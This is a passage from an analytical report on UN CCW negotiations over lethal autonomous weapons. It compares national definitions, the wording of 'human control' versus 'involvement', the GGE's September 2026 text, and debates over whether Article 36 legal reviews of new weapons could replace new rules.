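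| Definition | Is the gun a LAWS? | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|
| France | No | It does not learn or move by itself, and its crew supervise it |
| United Kingdom | No | It follows fixed rules and has no grasp of a commander's intent |
| Netherlands | Probably not | The crew switch it on and can switch it off |
| Switzerland | Yes | It takes over part of the targeting that IHL regulates |

The Swiss answer seems reasonable even for a weapon that shoots at missiles, because the gun has to distinguish a missile from other objects in the air, and mistakes can kill. Patriot batteries, which do a similar job on land, have shot down friendly aircraft.

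If a navy put the same gun on an uncrewed ship and the radio link failed, the Netherlands would probably now class it as autonomous, because nobody could intervene any more, although someone did send the ship. The United Kingdom would still not class it as autonomous, because the gun's capacity to understand has not changed. The French definition is harder to apply. The ship moves by itself and has lost its link, but a gun that follows fixed rules is still automatic rather than autonomous. France and the United Kingdom focused mainly on how sophisticated the machine is, so removing all humans from the scene may not be enough to make a simple weapon autonomous.

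In 2016 the United States said that Aegis was not a LAWS. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it quoted the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets after activation "without further intervention by an operator", and said that this was meant to describe weapons like Aegis and Phalanx. The two statements are consistent if LAWS means only future weapons, but then whether a weapon counts as a LAWS depends on when it was built rather than on what it does.

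### Were the definitions self-serving?

India's complaint that the definitions were "self-serving" had some basis. France, the United Kingdom and the United States all described the subject so as to exclude weapons they already used. Pakistan, which wanted a ban, preferred a broad definition based on the ability to select targets, covering both defensive and offensive use. India declined to offer its own definition and instead proposed that states agree on the "scope of discussion" and derive a definition from the purposes of the CCW.

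The states that India criticised could answer that their mandate was about emerging technologies. Navies had used automatic guns for decades without much controversy, and a ban based on a careless definition might have covered guns that protect a ship's crew. These states could also say that a definition can suit the state that proposes it and still be correct. Their best example is the Netherlands, which combined a narrow definition with a policy that restricted its own forces.

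That defence works less well for France and the United Kingdom, because a government gives up little by promising to be careful with a weapon it believes nobody will build. The ICRC also looked at existing weapons because LAWS would probably develop out of them. A remotely piloted Reaper drone and an autonomous version might differ only in their software. The ICRC asked states to explain how people controlled the systems they already had, but governments were unlikely to reveal much about how their missile defences worked.

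India was therefore right that interests had shaped the definitions, although this does not show which definition was best. The wide Swiss scope was more useful for a first discussion.

### How "control" became "involvement"

The chairs' reports of 2014 and 2015 recorded both support for meaningful human control and doubts about what it meant. By 2016 several delegations treated the choice of adjective as secondary. New Zealand wanted humans to keep control over critical functions, whether that control was called "meaningful, appropriate or effective". Pakistan accepted that the phrase "meaningful human control" had "gained some traction" but said it did not answer the technological, legal and moral questions.

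Biontino opened the 2016 meeting by saying he saw a shared view that states should not delegate lethal force to machines "without possibility of human intervention". The recommendations that states agreed on Friday were weaker. They recorded a general understanding that "views on appropriate human involvement with regard to lethal force" were of critical importance, and that both these views and the question of delegating the use of lethal force needed further consideration.

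The German chair had introduced "appropriate human involvement" because no delegation had used it before, so no side had to accept another's phrase. "Appropriate" came from the American vocabulary. "Involvement" is weaker than control or judgment, since even the person who switches on a weapon is involved in its use. The sentence also describes only *views* on involvement as important, so a state could accept it without agreeing that any human involvement was necessary. Biontino called the result a "rapprochement" between the two camps, while Wareham called the phrase awkward. The chair's 2016 report also left the dispute unresolved, and it passed to the GGE.

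### The GGE's text of September 2026

The GGE adopted its latest text by consensus on 4 September 2026, as part of a report on three years of work. The text's definition of LAWS, which the group calls a "working characterization", depends on what a weapon can do. According to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, the chair's June draft defined a LAWS as a weapon whose components can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by its operator. Delegations had argued for two years over whether to include "identify".

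Before the report was adopted, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained how the group understood the definition, according to a United Nations machine transcript. Neither a weapon's intended purpose nor its main function matters. The definition covers a weapon that is given a category of targets and selects among them itself. This differs from a case where soldiers have already picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation. On this reading the ship's gun probably counts as a LAWS, because the crew tell it to stop incoming missiles and it determines which objects those are. In den Bosch's test does not include the French and British conditions about learning and understanding intent.

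The wording on control moved closer to the American position. The draft of December 2025, which CCW GGE (2025) reproduces, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but by September this had become "control and human judgment". Delegations argued at length about this seemingly trivial change, as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026) records. Israel supported it because the old phrase suggested that people must control a weapon continuously while it operates. The United Kingdom agreed with the new order and said that human mechanisms were only one part of the controls an armed force uses, but Portugal insisted that control must be human.

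Singapore cited air defence as a case where continuous control would be impractical, because a missile may arrive within seconds. The ICRC said that IHL requires people to control a weapon's *effects* in each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. This position keeps the campaigners' focus on individual attacks and still allows a gun to fire by itself, provided that its users can anticipate and limit what it will hit.

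Some supporters of regulation were disappointed with the final report. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and judgment created no new legal standard. Russia called human control important for compliance with IHL but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take.

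## German, Dutch and US contributions on legal reviews of new weapons

Delegations that disagreed about human control agreed more readily that governments should check new weapons before using them. At the 2016 meeting, delegates spent much of Wednesday morning, 13 April, on weapons reviews, the legal check that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. Germany described its review procedure in a statement and circulated a paper about it. The Netherlands and the United States made proposals in their statements. The main dispute was whether better reviews could substitute for new rules, even temporarily.

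### What reviewers examine

A review starts with a description of the weapon and of how the armed forces mean to use it. Belgium's rules apply to lethal and non-lethal weapons and to ammunition, according to SIPRI (2017), a compendium of national procedures by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Reviewers then typically ask:

1. Does a treaty or customary rule ban this kind of weapon outright, as the CCW's protocol bans blinding lasers?
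2. Does it cause more suffering than its military purpose requires?
3. Can its users direct it at a particular military target and limit its effects?
4. Will it do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment?

Reviewers can also approve a weapon with conditions, for example for use only at sea.

The third question is easy to answer for a rifle, because the soldier aims it and judges when firing whether a particular shot is lawful. An autonomous weapon performs part of that judgment itself, so reviewers have to assess how well it will do so before anyone knows the situation in which it will be used. They need test results as well as legal texts to make that assessment.

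The most important properties in the tests are *reliability*, which is how consistently the weapon works as its designers intended, and *predictability*, which is how well its users can foresee what it will do. Israel told the meeting that the "end goal" of a review should be a weapon that is "reliable and predictable". Both properties are necessary but not sufficient, since a weapon that reliably and predictably attacks every warm engine would still be unlawful in a busy street.

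The conditions of use can greatly change the result. Suppose that a munition recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. In a desert with 100 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles, it would pick out about 95 tanks and probably no civilian vehicles. In a town with 10 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, it would pick out 9 or 10 tanks and about 20 civilian vehicles. A review based on a desert trial would therefore be a poor guide to results in the town, even if the munition's error rates were the same in both places.

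Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, doubted that testing could solve this problem. According to Acheson, he argued that the law expects a person to take responsibility for decisions in unpredictable situations, and that a programmer may be unable to build those decisions into a machine in advance. New Zealand asked whether states had the technical knowledge to tell if a breach of the law had occurred.

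A weapon may also need another legal review when it changes. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* says that under US Army policy, soldiers invalidate the original legal opinion if they substantially change a weapon's intended use or effects. It argues, with reference to the war in Ukraine, that a single central office cannot keep pace with such changes.

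### Germany's steering group and the Dutch guide

Germany told the meeting that its Federal Ministry of Defence had a permanent steering group responsible for legal reviews. According to Wareham, the paper Germany circulated gave more information and examples of the process. A permanent group can compare a new weapon with those it has already assessed, and engineers know whom to consult while they can still change the design. But even with a good procedure, the group still has to decide how much autonomy to accept.

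The Netherlands proposed a guide to best practices for legal reviews of new weapons, and gave "meaningful human control with respect to the deployment of autonomous weapons" as an example of a best practice. Reviewers who followed the guide would thus apply the standard that the Netherlands had just adopted as national policy.

Reviewers must decide whether international law prohibits a weapon, but no treaty mentioned meaningful human control. Dutch reviewers could apply the standard because their government required it, while reviewers in other countries could ignore it. The Netherlands could reply that an attack without such control would probably break the existing rules on distinction or precaution, so the standard only helps reviewers apply them. That argument is persuasive for a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict, but weaker for a predictable weapon in an empty stretch of sea,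 where a reviewer might find little human control and no likely breach of the law.

### The American "interim step"

The United States had wanted the CCW to concentrate on weapons reviews since at least November 2014, when the U.S. Delegation's *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2014) suggested work towards best practices. It made the idea more specific in April 2016, when Meier asked for the Fifth Review Conference to start work on a non-binding document describing a "comprehensive weapons review process", with policy, technical, legal and operational best practices.

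On the Wednesday, the U.S. delegation said that by a review it meant "more than a legal review of a weapon system". A lawyer reading a specification may find nothing illegal in a weapon that later fails because its operators misunderstand the display or its software mistakes a decoy for a target. The United States therefore wanted the process to cover engineering, training and military policy too. It said that ensuring a weapon is sufficiently predictable and reliable "takes on a particular significance" when the weapon has autonomous functions.

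Meier argued for starting with reviews because a shared document would make reviews of any weapon more consistent and thorough, and the CCW could write it while delegations were still debating what LAWS were. Meier also said that the document "would not endorse the development of LAWS", anticipating the objection that instructions for reviewing such weapons would make them seem acceptable.

The United States called this "an interim step" but did not commit itself to a later one. Meier said increasing understanding was more important than trying to decide possible outcomes. From the viewpoint of a government that wanted a ban, the interim step could easily become the final result. The document would have been useful alongside a treaty, since someone has to check whether a weapon complies with the treaty. On its own, it would have had the least effect on governments that did not want to review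 their weapons carefully.

The United States and Israel described their reviews, although neither has ratified Additional Protocol I. Some participants in the 2015 meetings argued that customary international law requires every state to conduct reviews. The U.S. Delegation's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) was more cautious, calling reviews "a good practice". It recommended that legal advisers take part regularly in a weapon's development and that states check modified weapons for new legal issues.

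### How other states conducted reviews

Six states outlined their procedures for reviewing new weapons during the CCW discussions of 2015, according to a briefing paper that the campaign group Article 36 prepared for the April 2016 meeting. Outside the CCW, France, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in a seminar on reviews. SIPRI's *Implementing Article 36 weapon reviews* summarises the seminar's main points.

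In 2016, Belgium shared a presentation by its Legal Review Commission. Belgium does not classify its reviews but gives access only to people who need to know their contents. Sweden briefly described its experience. Japan said its legal team shared a review internally at each phase of acquisition, and Russia said it strictly complied with its duty to review new weapons.

The United Kingdom listed five main areas that its reviewers consider. A month earlier, the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) had described the lawyers in the legal branch of its doctrine centre. They come from the navy, army and air force, are qualified barristers or solicitors, and normally serve for three years. The services take turns to provide the senior lawyer. The document also acknowledged growing scrutiny from academics, campaigners and the CCW.

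These accounts showed that several armed forces took reviews seriously. They mostly covered who carries out a review and when, but delegations worried about autonomous weapons also needed to know what the result would be.

### Could reviews replace new rules?

Just Security names 14 states that regarded reviews as critical to the lawful use of autonomous weapons, and treats China and India as the exceptions. But Brazil agreed with China, and Zambia said that a ban must be "on the table" because reviews were not sufficient.

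China saw some value in reviews but criticised their "deficiencies" as "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms". The government that wants a weapon also decides whether it is lawful, and other countries have no right to see the reasoning or appeal. China also asked whether states reviewed biological and cyber weapons before using them. Much of IHL depends on governments supervising their own forces, but self-discipline is a greater problem in reviews of autonomous weapons because governments had not agreed how much autonomy the law allows.

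India observed that not all states conducted reviews, and asked those that did how many times they had rejected a weapon during study, at deployment or after deployment. Wareham's account of the session records no figures in reply. The group Article 36 found a lack of evidence that reviews had prevented armies from adopting problematic weapons. It may well be that lawyers often get a design changed early, which leaves no rejection to count, but outsiders cannot check this while the reviews are secret.

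The group's briefing paper made the fullest case against relying on reviews. Fewer than thirty states were known to have a review procedure, and outsiders knew little about the workings of many of these procedures. Nobody knew whether every state that might build or buy autonomous weapons had one. The group accepted that it would be welcome if a shared guide helped more governments to start reviews, but thought this would take years and divert effort from an agreement on LAWS.

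States can describe their review procedures without revealing secrets about what a weapon can do. Several delegations favoured sharing procedures, but this would not show which weapons had passed review or why. The ICRC suggested that states also explain how they had satisfied themselves that existing weapons with autonomous functions complied with IHL. It also recommended that states consider sharing information when a weapon fails a review. The group Article 36 found no evidence that any state had shared such information.

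Reviewers also applied different standards. Some considered human rights law or likely changes in the law, and others did not. The American document could have reduced these differences, but even with a common procedure, two governments could test the munition described above, find the same error rate in the town and still disagree about whether to approve it, because no rule sets an acceptable rate.

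The group's broadest objection was that a review judges one weapon, while LAWS would change the role of people in war generally. For example, reviewers might approve a ship's gun that fires at missiles by itself, then a version that also fires at drones, and later one that fires at crewed aircraft. Each step might seem small and lawful, and each approval would make the next easier, but nobody would have decided whether machines should choose human targets. The group thought it wrong to leave that decision to small teams made up mostly of lawyers.

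The United Kingdom, by contrast, saw no need for a pre-emptive ban as long as states ensured that weapons "can be used lawfully before being sanctioned for use". Another government, which the group quotes without naming, had described the review process as "developed exactly for situations like the one we are now facing". Legal review is a good answer to worries about a badly designed weapon, but it does not address the ethical objection because it tests only whether a weapon is lawful.

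In 2015 the ICRC welcomed the attention to reviews but said that states could not leave the "fundamental questions" about the human role "solely" to them. The group Article 36 also valued reviews and wanted the CCW to discuss them for all weapons, separately from LAWS. With Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, it was studying how governments regulate medicines, pesticides, nuclear power and police weapons. Early findings pointed to continuing checks after approval, independent enforcement and clear political responsibility for the result. These ideas addressed China's complaint about self-discipline more directly than a guide to best practices would have.

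### India's addition to the recommendations

The 2016 chair's report recorded both support for legal reviews and doubts about them. According to Roele, the report, which Biontino presented in September, noted that some states considered existing reviews inadequate for LAWS and described greater transparency about reviews as a way to build confidence between states.

The April recommendations also mentioned weapons reviews, but India objected to the wording on the final afternoon. It said it was "willing to live with" the reference but asked for the words "in the context of LAWS". Cuba supported India, and the meeting accepted the change.

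India has not ratified Additional Protocol I, and it probably wanted to avoid a text implying that it had a general duty to review all its weapons. India's addition moved the text away from the American idea of a guide for any new weapon. It also went against the position of the group Article 36, which wanted the CCW to discuss reviews more widely.

According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017), the Review Conference passed the April recommendations, including the reference to reviews, to the GGE. It did not commission the American document. During the conference, Canada held a lunchtime event on legal reviews, which UNODA lists for 13 December.

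### Reviews in the GGE

The Netherlands and Switzerland wrote a joint working paper, *Weapons Review Mechanisms*, for the GGE's first session in November 2017. It combined the Dutch interest in best practices with the Swiss interest in compliance. SIPRI published its compendium the following month, so governments could compare their procedures without waiting for the CCW to organise an exchange.

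Such exchanges had limits. The US Department of Defense answered SIPRI's questions with a guide to existing US sources. It asked readers to cite those sources instead of its answer, and said that nothing in the answer revised US legal views.

In March 2019, delegations to the GGE discussed how reviews of weapons with autonomous functions could help states comply with IHL, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*. The group adopted eleven guiding principles that year. Principle (e) repeats the duty in Article 36 almost word for word, but begins "in accordance with States' obligations under international law", which leaves open what states outside Additional Protocol I have to do. The GGE's 2019 report also said that states could decide freely how to conduct reviews and that a voluntary exchange of best practices could be beneficial. The group thus encouraged what the United States had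 proposed, but did not produce the detailed document that Meier had requested.

By 2022 Switzerland no longer thought legal reviews were sufficient. If states made the phrase "control and human judgment" in the GGE's September 2026 text binding, reviewers in different countries would share a test of the kind the Netherlands suggested in 2016, but they would still have to decide what the phrase means for a particular weapon.

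It is unclear whether more states conduct reviews now than in 2016. Article 36 of the Protocol does not require governments to report their reviews to any international body, so there is no official count. The figure of fewer than thirty covered only states known to have review procedures. It could rise because a government published an old procedure, and it would not change if a government started reviewing its weapons in secret.
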